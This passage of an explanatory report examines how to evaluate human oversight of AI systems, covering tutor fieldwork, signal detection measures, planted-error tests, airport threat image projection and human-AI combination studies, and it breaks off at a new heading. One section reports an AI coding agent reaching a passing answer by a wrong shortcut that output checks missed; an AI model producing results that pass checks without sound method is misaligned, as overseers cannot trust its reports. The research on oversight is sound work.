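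Once participants had given up on checking everything, they had to choose what to check, and two members of the same group made opposite choices. One checked answers with full marks, which seemed efficient but could only lower marks, and felt bad about it. The other looked for marks that were too strict, so that no student would fail because of the system's mistake, and found the work more satisfying. Both were overseeing the same system under the same instructions but preventing different harms. An evaluator who had not specified beforehand which harms the oversight should prevent could not say which of them was doing the job properly.

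The workshops are weak evidence about habits in an established job, since the participants had never used AI support for marking and worked on the task for only 20 minutes. In a real job, they might well have stopped re-marking everything by the second week. The researchers also studied how participants approached the task and what they needed, and did not score their accuracy. Still, the finding gives evaluators a reason to check whether overseers repeat the AI system's work. Overseers who do this may catch many errors in a short test but be unable to keep up with the normal volume.

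Faas and colleagues combined what they had heard with SMART, a model from work psychology in which good work is stimulating, gives people a sense of mastery, leaves them some autonomy, connects them with others and makes tolerable demands. These qualities matter for effectiveness because bored or discouraged overseers may stop paying attention, or stop caring whether they reduce the risk.

### Three months with eight tutors

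The later study applied the same model to a real job. Eight tutors at a German university oversaw the learning assistant, which 159 students used for weekly exercises. Besides teaching and marking, the tutors had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The researchers, who were not part of the teaching team, attended twelve weekly meetings, held workshops after six and twelve weeks, and handed out four questionnaires.

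In week 9, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter the chats, save some for later, share them with one another and send messages to students. Tutors also received comments on their own feedback. The researchers rewrote the assistant's standing instructions based on the feedback so far, mainly to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing. The lecturer had held back any such change until then to check the quality of the feedback. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant that the tutors monitored the assistant for about two months without being able to correct it.

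The tutors found the workload manageable and had plenty of freedom in how they did it. They mainly complained that the work was repetitive, that they could not see what their feedback achieved, and that the work did little to connect them with the students. One described it as "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The tutors also lacked a shared idea of how the assistant should behave. One noticed having judged something a problem in one chat and acceptable in another.

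Of the new features, the tutors particularly valued the filter, because it let them pick the more interesting chats. This probably made the work better but may not have improved the oversight. Students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant and the tutors skipped most of them, so if they chose by interest, a dull chat with a serious mistake could easily go unread. The ordinary feedback form covered only the chat as a whole, so one tutor used another new feature, messages to students, to point out errors in particular answers.

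The methods sometimes gave different results. In the second workshop, tutors praised the sharing feature, and one said that it created "a sense of community". Yet in the questionnaires, all but one rated the task as only as sociable as before, or less so. The researchers suggest that the feature made the tutors more aware of what was still missing. That is possible, but the tutors' other work was also increasing at the end of the semester, and eight people are too few to tell which explanation is right. An evaluator who had used only the workshop or only the questionnaires would have drawn a more confident conclusion than the evidence supports.

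The tutors had only about three weeks with the new interface, and the study measured their experience of the work. It does not show whether they caught more of the assistant's mistakes at the end than at the beginning, or whether they helped any student learn more statistics.

### A correct result from a wrong method

When an AI agent has taken many steps to produce an output, the evaluator has to trace the output back through those steps as well as follow the decision from output to consequence. Passi and Singh (2026) explain why in *The Oversight Fallacy*, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory whose members were testing how well AI coding agents did ordinary laboratory tasks.

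In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. It should have averaged each fly's speeds, then averaged those results across the group. Instead, it used a single fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The team found the mistake only when they looked at how the agent had reached its answer, which the lead researcher called "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could give a badly wrong answer with a different set of flies.

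The same researcher had a quick visual check for another task, in which an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if their traces on a graph do not, something has gone wrong. But he also described an error that would pass this check. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them carelessly can attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program still runs and the graph looks plausible. This is a reason to ask overseers which signs they look for, and then work out which errors would leave those signs unchanged.

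Like Sterz and colleagues, Passi and Singh hold that overseers need both knowledge and control, and they add that the makers of the agents they observed gave too little weight to knowledge and observation. They divide oversight by timing into checking afterwards, monitoring during the run, and steering, which means setting limits and giving instructions before the agent starts. Steering is easy to leave off the list of interventions, but whoever writes the instructions decides how much is left to the agent's judgement, and so how much the overseer has to check later. The laboratory's members debated how much of the scientific method to write into an agent's instructions, because very detailed ones might give it the solution.

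A complete record may be too long for anyone to use. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The log was 7,230 words long and would take about half an hour to read. An organisation that relies on such logs for oversight should be able to say who reads them and when.

The case of the flies shows that checking only the final output can miss a serious fault, but it doesn't show how often this happens. The oversight was also probably better than usual, because examining agents was the laboratory members' job. A biologist who just wanted the answer would have had less reason to look further.

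### Turning a description into a test

Samples of eight tutors, twelve markers and one laboratory are enough to discover that a problem exists, but too small to estimate how common it is. A small number of visits matters less when the evaluator is describing a single workplace, as long as the visits include the night shift and the busiest day. The evaluator can reasonably stop following decisions when new ones no longer add people or steps to the description, and can then use the system's records to check whether the pattern holds on the shifts that nobody visited.

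People may also work more carefully while someone is watching. In the tutor study, the researchers tried to limit this by staying silent in the weekly meetings and not recording them, but they could not rule it out. If the software stores the time of each review, the evaluator can compare days with and without a visitor. If overseers spend forty seconds on each output during the visit and ten seconds the week after, the description needs correcting.

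None of these methods gives a detection rate, which is their most serious limitation. An observer who sees an overseer accept 50 outputs usually does not know which were wrong. Researchers can measure this rate by planting known errors, and the fieldwork makes such a test more realistic by showing which errors matter, where they enter the process and how much time overseers normally have.

Even then, somebody has to decide what counts as an error. A detection rate for the tutors would not have been meaningful, because they had no common standard for how the assistant should behave. The researchers thought a better interface could have displayed a standard or helped the tutors discuss one, but that the teaching team or another responsible body should choose it. If nobody chooses a standard, each overseer has to decide alone, in each chat, what counts as an error, and the evaluator has no agreed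 set of errors to count.

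## Choosing what to measure

Given a standard for what counts as an error, an evaluator can count how many errors the overseer catches. This count is not enough, because an overseer who overrode every output would catch every error. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, which began as an account of how people detect physical signals such as tones. The theory treats how well people can distinguish a signal from background noise separately from how much evidence they need before they report one. In oversight, the signal is an error in the AI system's output.

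### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a city uses an AI system to decide claims for housing benefit, and a caseworker reviews every decision and can reverse it. The system decides 10,000 claims and gets 200 of them wrong. The evaluator knows which ones, having either planted the errors or had independent reviewers recheck the claims. Each review then has one of four outcomes.

| | Caseworker overrides | Caseworker accepts | Total |
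|---|---|---|---|
| The system's decision was wrong | 120 errors corrected | 80 errors missed | 200 |
| The system's decision was correct | 490 new errors | 9,310 correct decisions kept | 9,800 |

Her detection rate, H, and her false intervention rate, F, are:

H = 120 / 200 = 60%

F = 490 / 9,800 = 5%

The caseworker's review raises the number of wrong decisions from 200 to 570, made up of the 80 she missed and the 490 she created, although neither rate looks alarming. She decides 9,430 claims correctly, or 94%, but 98% would have been correct if she had accepted every decision. Correct decisions originally outnumbered wrong ones by 49 to 1, so overturning a small share of them created more errors than she removed by catching most of the wrong ones.

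Trained people can make a good system worse in this way. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified recorded heart sounds with an AI system's advice. While the system was right 90% of the time, participants were right only about 81% of the time.

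### Sensitivity and the response criterion

Some of the system's wrong decisions look suspicious to the caseworker and others look fine, while some correct decisions look suspicious too. Signal detection theory represents this as two overlapping bell curves on a scale of suspicion, one for correct decisions and one for wrong ones. Sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If d′ is zero, the curves coincide and she can't tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The response criterion, c, is the level of suspicion at which she starts to override. It is measured from the midpoint between the two centres, and a higher value means that a decision has to look more suspicious before she overrides it.

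An evaluator can calculate both from the two rates:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, and any spreadsheet can calculate it. Here z(0.60) is 0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64. This gives a d′ of about 1.9, which means the caseworker can tell wrong decisions from correct ones fairly well, and a c of about 0.7, which means she already leans towards accepting.

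These formulas assume that both curves are normal and equally wide. They also do not work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. If an overseer catches all 25 errors in a test, a common correction is to enter 24.5 out of 25, although a longer or harder test would be better.

The distinction is useful when performance changes. Suppose the caseworker's detection rate falls from 60% to 45% late in her shift. If her false intervention rate is still 5%, d′ has fallen to about 1.5, and she has become worse at recognising errors. She may need a break. If her false intervention rate has fallen to 2%, d′ is still about 1.9, and she has only become more reluctant to override. Over 10,000 claims, she would then leave 306 wrong decisions, compared with 570 before the change, even though she catches fewer of the system's errors. An evaluator who recorded only detections would treat both changes as the same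 problem. *Beyond detection rate* applies signal detection theory to this kind of decline in sustained attention.

Automation bias tends to raise the criterion, so the overseer needs more evidence to reject an output. It can also reduce sensitivity (d′) if people stop looking at the evidence. Cigna's doctors, for example, probably had a d′ close to zero. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, in which people prefer a human's prediction even when the algorithm is more accurate. It tends to lower the criterion. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* reports evidence of this aversion in experts as well as lay people.

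### The break-even rate

How often could the caseworker wrongly override a correct decision before her work did more harm than good? Let N be the number of decisions and p the share that the system gets wrong. She removes H × p × N errors and adds F × (1 − p) × N. The two are equal when

F = H × p / (1 − p)

With H at 60% and p at 2%, this gives 0.60 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. At that rate she would correct 120 errors and create 120 new ones. Her actual rate of 5% is about four times the break-even rate. Even an overseer who caught every error would create more errors than she corrected if her false intervention rate exceeded about 2%.

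The limit on the caseworker's false intervention rate depends heavily on the system's accuracy. If the system got 10% of claims wrong, the limit would be 6.7%, and the same caseworker would reduce the errors from 1,000 to 850. If it got only 0.2% wrong, the limit would be about 0.12%. A city that switches to a more accurate system may therefore find that the same caseworker, working as she did before, now adds more errors than she corrects.

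Telling her to override less often wouldn't be enough. With the same sensitivity, a stricter criterion lowers both rates, and she would break even only when she overrode about 0.5% of correct decisions and caught about a quarter of the wrong ones. At best, she would catch 27 errors and create 13, leaving 186. To keep catching 60% while wrongly overriding only 1.2%, she would need a d′ of about 2.5, perhaps through training or better information.

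The calculation assumes that every justified override corrects the error, that every false override creates one, and that all errors are equally serious. The first assumption fails if she spots a wrong benefit payment but replaces it with another wrong amount. The second fails if an override only sends the claim to a colleague. If the colleague confirmed all 120 justified overrides and reversed 370 of the 490 false ones, 200 errors would remain, the same number as without oversight.

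### The ambiguity of override rates

Many organisations know how often their overseers override the system, because the software records it. The caseworker overrides 610 of 10,000 decisions, or 6.1%. Someone who overrode 610 decisions at random would have the same override rate but would catch only about 12 of the 200 errors.

| | Caseworker | Random overrides | Same sensitivity, best criterion | Accepts everything |
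|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 6.1% | 6.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| System's errors caught | 120 | 12 | 27 | 0 |
| New errors | 490 | 598 | 13 | 0 |
| Errors left | 570 | 786 | 186 | 200 |

The person who makes the fewest errors overrides about one decision in 250, which a manager could easily mistake for rubber-stamping. A low override rate may mean the system is good, the overseer is not paying attention, or both. A rising rate may mean the system has got worse or the overseer has lost trust in it. An override rate near zero is still a reason to investigate, especially where the system is known to make many errors, but it isn't enough to show that oversight is failing.

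A log of only the system's output and the final decision also doesn't show whether the overseer ever formed an independent view. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI result and the final decision, and examining changes from correct to incorrect as well as useful corrections. It describes an experiment by Edström and co-authors in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Their biopsy recommendations were 69.8% accurate before they used the AI system's result and 69.2% accurate afterwards. Such a small change in the average could mean that few operators changed their recommendations or that good and bad changes cancelled out, and the individual decisions are needed to tell which happened.

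### When some errors cost more than others

Different errors are seldom equally bad, although it is convenient to assume they are. In an example from *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, someone looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle or drive to work. Driving on a dry day and cycling on a wet one are both mistakes, but few people would mind them equally.

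For the housing claims, suppose that all 200 of the system's errors are refusals of families who are entitled to help, and that all 490 of the caseworker's false overrides grant money to people who are not. If a wrongful refusal does ten times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the system alone does 200 × 10 = 2,000 units of harm. With the caseworker, 80 wrongful refusals remain and the total is 80 × 10 + 490 = 1,290. The caseworker therefore reduces the harm by about a third, despite almost tripling the number of errors.

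The oversight does as much good as harm if a wrongful refusal is about 4.1 times (490 / 120) as harmful as a wrongful payment. An evaluator can report this ratio and let the city decide whether wrongful refusals are at least that much worse. This seems better than hiding a single weight in the result, because officials may agree that refusals are much worse without agreeing on an exact figure.

How readily an overseer should intervene also depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so no value of c is good for every job. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which the best criterion depends on how common the targets are, on the harms and benefits of each outcome, and on how closely other items resemble the targets. If a missed error and a needless override are equally harmful, the caseworker overrides far too readily. If a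 missed error is ten times as harmful, her criterion is nearly ideal, and she could not reduce the total harm below about 1,274 units without improving her sensitivity.

Overseers may weigh the consequences of a decision differently from the people it affects. Gaube and colleagues include the perceived costs of errors and interventions among the influences on how overseers interpret what they see. If a caseworker's manager complains about wrongful payments, but she hears nothing about families she wrongly leaves without help, she has a reason to set her criterion for approving payments too high. It makes sense for an evaluator to ask how each kind of mistake affects the overseer personally.

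### Time to detect and time to a safe stop

A correction may come too late. If 30 of the caseworker's 120 corrections arrive after the families affected have lost their homes, she has caught 60% of the errors but only 45% in time. For a process that keeps running, the evaluator needs to measure two times, both starting when the error appears. Time to detect ends when the overseer recognises the error, and time to a safe stop ends when the error can do no further harm.

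In the earlier example of a painkiller pump, the nurse on the day shift pressed the stop button after seven minutes, but the drug's effect did not begin to fade until the eighth. A test that stopped timing when she pressed the button would have overstated the safety margin. Timing detection and stopping separately also helps identify the right remedy. Slow detection may call for a better alarm, while quick detection followed by a slow stop may be due to staffing or to a rule that makes the nurse wait for permission.

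Average response times can be misleading. If nurses make nine pumps safe in seven minutes each and a tenth in 17, the average is eight minutes, which is within the ten-minute limit, but one patient is harmed. Errors that nobody notices have no detection time, so leaving them out makes the overseers look faster. A more useful figure is the share of all errors that the overseers made safe within the limit, counting undetected errors as failures.

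Faster interventions can also be less accurate. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as accumulating evidence until there is enough to justify intervening. A nurse who waits for another minute of breathing data may judge better whether the patient is in danger, but has a minute less to act. If the hospital rewards only fast stops, nurses may stop pumps that are working properly and leave patients in pain. The evaluator should therefore report intervention times together with the false intervention rate.

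### Harm prevented

Oversight is effective if it reduces harm, so the ideal measure is the harm that would have happened without the overseer minus the harm that happened with one. Nobody can observe the first quantity directly while the overseer is working, but the evaluator can estimate it from the errors the overseer caught in time, the likely severity of each, and the chance that something else would have prevented the harm. If 50 of the 120 families would have won an appeal anyway, the caseworker saved them a long wait, but not a permanent loss of the benefit. The evaluator then has to subtract the harm caused by false overrides from the total.

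Whether oversight counts as successful depends on what the evaluator compares it with. Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible criteria: the human and the AI system together do better than the system alone, or they do no worse than the human would without it. If caseworkers deciding all 10,000 claims unaided would get 800 wrong, the present arrangement, with 570 errors, passes the second test, though it still fails the first. A city considering whether to drop the system needs the second comparison, but only the first shows whether the caseworker's review reduces the system's errors.

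### Unfairness that appears only across many cases

In their paper on signal detection, Langer and colleagues count unfair outputs as errors alongside inaccurate ones, but point out that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. That choice affects which outputs count as unfair. If 50% of one group of job applicants and 40% of another are qualified, a company that invites exactly the qualified applicants treats equally qualified people alike but invites a larger share of the first group.

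Even with an agreed standard, a single case may contain no visible error. In the hiring system described earlier, which scores recorded job interviews, suppose transcription mistakes take three points off the score of every applicant with a strong accent. The company rejects anyone below 60. A manager who reviews an applicant with a score of 58 watches the recording and finds the score reasonable, because careful assessors often differ by five points. The manager would find 61 reasonable too, and so sees no reason to override the score. But if 80 of every 1,000 such applicants should have scored between 60 and 63, the company rejects those 80 because of their accents.

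The manager could detect 100% of badly garbled transcripts and still miss all of this. Among 20 applicants with strong accents in a month, the manager would expect to see only one or two of the affected people, and couldn't recognise them. Someone has to compare the scores of equally qualified applicants across groups, with enough cases to tell a real difference from chance. Gaube and colleagues therefore assign group fairness to oversight of many tasks over time. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than physicians under time pressure to track shifts between groups of patients.

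*On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty of detecting bias to missing contrast cases. Someone may see a civil servant treat an immigrant rudely without knowing how they treat everyone else. An evaluator can sometimes supply the contrast, for example by having speakers with different accents read the same interview answers and comparing the scores the system gives them. This would show whether the system treats the speakers unequally, but not whether a manager would notice it in ordinary work.

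Jakob and colleagues also tested how people flag possible gender discrimination. In most of their five studies, participants learned a rule, based on three performance scores, for who deserved a pay raise, and then reviewed a panel's decisions. The rule let them recognise an undeserved outcome from a single case, which many real overseers can't do. The harm a decision caused had a small effect on participants' sensitivity but a large effect on their response bias. They were more ready to suspect discrimination when the panel had denied a raise than when it had granted one. The decisions came from human supervisors, so the finding may not carry over fully to AI systems. Still, it is a reason not to measure unfairness by the number of complaints or flags, since undeserved favours may attract few of either.

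The overseer can also be a source of unfairness. Suppose that, of the 200 wrong housing decisions, 120 concern families who speak the local language and 80 concern families who don't. If the caseworker corrects 84 of the first group and 36 of the second, her overall detection rate is still 60%, but it is 70% for one group and 45% for the other. Her false interventions may be just as uneven. Reviewing individual cases is still useful because some unfairness is visible in a single file, such as a refusal that cites a claimant's nationality where the law makes it irrelevant, but evaluators also need to compare groups.

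### Which measures to report

An evaluator should report the detection rate, the false intervention rate and the share of outputs that are wrong, because readers can calculate the net number of errors from those three figures. The evaluator should next add costs, times and group comparisons, depending on the harms that the oversight should prevent. The Dagstuhl seminar report by Langer and colleagues also suggests measuring how closely overseers follow their protocol. This is easy to measure but is a weak indicator of harm if the protocol is poor.

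| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | How often the overseer rejects outputs | Random overrides can produce the same rate |
| Share of right calls | How often the overseer accepts correct outputs or overrides wrong ones | When 2% of outputs are wrong, accepting everything scores 98% |
| Detection rate | The share of wrong outputs caught | Overriding everything scores 100% |
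| False intervention rate | The share of correct outputs wrongly overridden | Accepting everything scores 0%, and a low rate can still mean many new errors |
| Sensitivity (d′) | How well the overseer tells wrong outputs from correct ones | An overseer with good sensitivity can still add errors by overriding too readily |
| Response criterion (c) | How much evidence the overseer needs before overriding | The best value changes with the share of wrong outputs and the costs |
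| Errors left, compared with the AI system alone | Whether the overseer removes more errors than they add | A trivial error counts as much as a disastrous one |
| Errors weighted by cost | Whether the overseer reduces the total cost of errors | The result depends on weights that people may dispute |
| Time to detect | How quickly the overseer recognises an error | Errors that nobody notices drop out of the average |
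| Share of errors made safe within the limit | Whether interventions come early enough | Unnecessary stops can raise the figure |
| Compliance with the protocol | Whether overseers do what the organisation asks | Overseers can follow a useless protocol perfectly |
| Harm prevented | Whether the oversight achieves its purpose | It rests on an estimate of what would have happened without the overseer |
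| Differences between groups | Unfair patterns that single cases hide | Small samples can create or conceal a difference, and fairness standards can conflict |

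## Testing overseers with planted errors

An evaluator who plants errors inserts known wrong outputs among the ordinary ones and counts how many the overseer catches.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast empirical tests of this kind with checklists. One checklist item might be whether overseers have learned about their tendency to overtrust AI systems. This is easy to check, but an overseer could satisfy it and still miss every error. A test is harder to run because it needs people who can design and interpret an experiment. Its result also may not hold in another workplace.

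### Choosing the errors

Planted errors should resemble the harmful errors that the system makes. Records of past overrides contain only errors that somebody caught, so a test built from them alone would be too easy. Successful appeals, complaints and independent rechecks of accepted outputs provide errors that overseers missed. In the example of the city that uses AI to decide housing claims, the evaluator might take a claim that the system wrongly refused, change the names and dates, and put it back in the queue.

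Someone other than the test's designer should confirm that each planted output is wrong and that the outputs counted as correct are correct. Otherwise, the test may penalize overseers for correct judgments. It also helps to have a few experienced caseworkers, who will not take the test themselves, try to pick out the planted claims from a mixed pile without checking the facts. If they do better than chance, a superficial feature, such as an odd date format, is giving the planted claims away.

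The test also needs correct outputs to measure the false intervention rate. Some of these should look suspicious, because a caseworker who can tell an obviously wrong claim from an obviously correct one may still misjudge less obvious claims.

### Why overseers miss rare errors

Making half the outputs wrong would produce the most information about detection per hour of testing, but it would probably also make the overseers look better than they are. In an experiment by Wolfe and co-authors, described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

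Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, discuss three possible reasons for this effect. People who seldom find anything may stop searching sooner. They may look straight at a target but want more evidence before they report it. Or they may look in the wrong places because they no longer have the target's features in mind.

The researchers also tested a remedy. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The researchers then added 50 displays, each followed by feedback showing where any T was. For about half the students, the added displays were spread through the task and all contained a T. For the rest, they were grouped in the middle and half contained one. Both versions helped students find more of the other Ts, and false alarms remained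 rare. In a later experiment, students looked for either of two letters, one of which appeared in 80% of the added displays. They found 78.9% of the other instances of that letter, up from 70.5%. For the second letter, which appeared in 20% of the added displays, the rise was three percentage points, which could have been chance.

Planting errors can raise the detection rate that the evaluator is trying to measure, mainly for errors like the planted ones. This is good for safety but makes the usual rate harder to measure. If the city plants only claims with a wrong income, its caseworkers may get better at spotting wrong incomes but not wrong household sizes. The evaluator should therefore plant a mix of errors in roughly the proportions that occur naturally and keep the overall share of wrong outputs close to normal. If errors are so rare that such a test would take years, the evaluator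 can plant more of them but should report that the measured detection rate is probably too high.

The effect of rarity may be larger or smaller for a caseworker, who weighs facts in a file rather than searching a picture for a letter. Planting errors also may not be the best way to improve detection. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

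### Fictional threats in airport baggage

Airports have for years tested security screeners by planting fake threats in their live work. Software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, involving 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019.

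The fictional threats appeared in 2.9% of images. Real threats are much rarer, at well below 1% of bags according to *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026). Screeners knew that the software was testing them, but not on which bags. When a screener pressed the button to report a threat, the software immediately showed whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener examined the bag again without the fictional threat. Otherwise, staff inspected the bag.

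The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, so Buser and colleagues could compare the two tests. Screeners found the real item in 79% of the 1,184 covert tests that the researchers analysed. Their odds of finding it were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation in their score on fictional threats. But screeners scored higher overall on fictional threats than on real items. One likely reason is that the added images can look artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked screeners to rate such images, and according to Buser and colleagues about a third looked unrealistic. A screener who catches 90% of the fictional threats will probably catch fewer than 90% of real ones, though the score still helps to distinguish stronger screeners from weaker ones.

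Average scores rose over the four years. The screeners may have improved, or they may have come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least a tenth of the images every year. The data could not separate the two explanations. A city with 30 planted claims would face the same problem much sooner.

The airport's method could not measure false alarms, a gap that other evaluators should avoid. The software recorded only the total number of rejected bags that contained no fictional threat, and many of those rejections were justified because the bags broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Without a false alarm rate, the researchers could not calculate d′, which would have distinguished screeners who recognised threats from those who pressed the button more readily.

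Telling overseers that tests take place, but not when, seems a sensible compromise for AI systems too. Complete secrecy might produce more natural behaviour, but overseers who found out could lose trust in their employer. Buser and colleagues warn that even with announced tests, a screener who learns that a bag contains no fictional threat may wrongly assume that it contains no threat at all. Frequent covert tests help by making screeners more likely to expect threats. They also cover work that the software can't test, such as searching bags by hand.

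Immediate feedback helps overseers learn, but an evaluator who wants to know how they perform without coaching should withhold feedback until the test is over.

### Keeping a live test harmless

A caseworker who misses a planted refusal could leave a real family without housing, whereas a screener who misses a fictional gun endangers nobody. The evaluator should therefore use invented claimants or have the software hold every decision on a planted case before it takes effect. Someone who knows about the test should also be on duty to cancel its consequences, for example if a caseworker reports an invented claimant to the police.

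If nothing can reliably stop a planted error before it causes harm, the test should be run in a simulator. A hospital should not, for example, set a patient's painkiller pump to a dangerous dose to find out whether a nurse notices. Planted cases also take up working time. If 2% of the claims in a queue are invented, caseworkers have 2% less time for real ones. An accident and emergency department may need to suspend testing on a busy night.

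Overseers also need protection. According to Buser and colleagues, EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A score used this way has to reflect the screener's ability more than luck, which requires many planted errors.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the caseworkers catch 16 of 20 planted errors. Their detection rate in the test is 80%, but the rate they would achieve over thousands of errors could be quite different. A 95% confidence interval gives a plausible range for it. If evaluators repeated the test many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate. One common formula, the Wilson interval, is:

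[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share caught, n is the number of planted errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Outputs needed if 2% are planted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | 5,000 |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% | 20,000 |

If the city requires a detection rate of at least 75%, only the largest of these tests gives reasonable confidence that its caseworkers meet the requirement. Halving the width of the interval requires roughly four times as many planted errors. Even if caseworkers catch all of 20 planted errors, the interval's lower limit is about 84%.

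At 100 claims a day, one caseworker would need 50 working days to review 5,000 outputs. Twenty caseworkers could do it in two and a half days, but the result would measure the team as a whole and could hide one person who catches almost nothing. The formula also assumes that catches and misses are independent, but one person's results tend to be similar, so 100 errors spread over ten people give a less precise estimate than the table suggests. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between results from the same person, the 100 errors give about as much information as 53 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 67% to 89%. Showing everyone the same ten errors would make the estimate even less reliable, because it would depend heavily on how hard those ten were to catch.

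Judging individuals takes even more planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them rather than chance. In the earlier years, about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, and reaching that level took between 159 and 324 threats, depending on the half-year. If 100 threats give a reliability of 0.7, their formula gives about 0.3 for 20 threats. An employer who ranked staff on 20 planted errors each might therefore be ranking them mostly by chance.

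The false intervention rate also has a margin of error. If a caseworker wrongly overrides 5 of 500 correct claims, her rate is 1%, with an interval from about 0.4% to 2.3%. That interval includes the break-even rate of 1.2% from the earlier housing example, so we can't tell from this test whether she removes more errors than she adds. A test with a realistic error rate contains many correct outputs, which helps narrow the interval.

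### Comparing the overseer with the AI alone and the person alone

The evaluator can usually score the AI system alone by checking its outputs before anyone reviews them. To score people alone, the evaluator needs a group that decides the same cases without seeing the system's answers. People should be assigned at random to this group or the one that sees the answers, and nobody should see the same case twice, because they might remember it.

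*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. *Humanwashing* cites this review. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In more than 95% of the arrangements, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an overseer does.

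Whether people improved the AI's results depended on who was better at the task. Vaccaro and co-authors describe an experiment in which people had to detect fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. An evaluator who had tested only people with and without the AI would have reported a gain of 14 percentage points and missed that the people made the AI's results four points worse. When the same researchers used bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

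These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since combined 420 papers on generative AI and found the same pattern. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a score for the AI alone, which is the baseline an evaluator of oversight needs most.

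Both averages combine very different tasks, and the results varied widely. The averages are a good reason to measure all three conditions, but a city can't use them to predict how its own caseworkers would do.

The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with physicians who receive error-free ones. The difference in performance between the two groups shows how much harm the wrong advice does, which a detection rate alone doesn't.

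### When the system gets worse

A test can also examine whether overseers notice that the whole system has deteriorated. Schlicker and colleagues did this in their heart-sound study of 48 physicians and final-year medical students by making the AI less reliable in steps. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that the AI's advice was right 90% of the time at first, then 60%, then 50%, and finally never. Participants' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%.

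Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 90% at the start and zero at the end, so the participants had clearly not given up their own judgement. But even when all the advice was wrong, they still gave the wrong answer about 42% of the time. Only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. A hospital that relies on its physicians to report a failing system could therefore go a long time without learning of the failure.

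One group had to form a view before seeing the AI's answer, a common remedy for automation bias. In the final stage they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The lack of improvement is notable because this remedy ought to help most when the AI is always wrong, as it was here. But the sample was small, with 48 people in two groups, so the study is better evidence that judging first did not help than that it did harm.

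In the final stage, the researchers also mismatched what participants heard and what they saw. This may have made the cases harder, so bad advice may not explain the whole fall in accuracy. About 38% of participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly. Neely doubts that credit officers or claims assessors would do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. That is only a guess, since a claims assessor may have a whole file to check the output against.

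### Overseers of discriminatory advice

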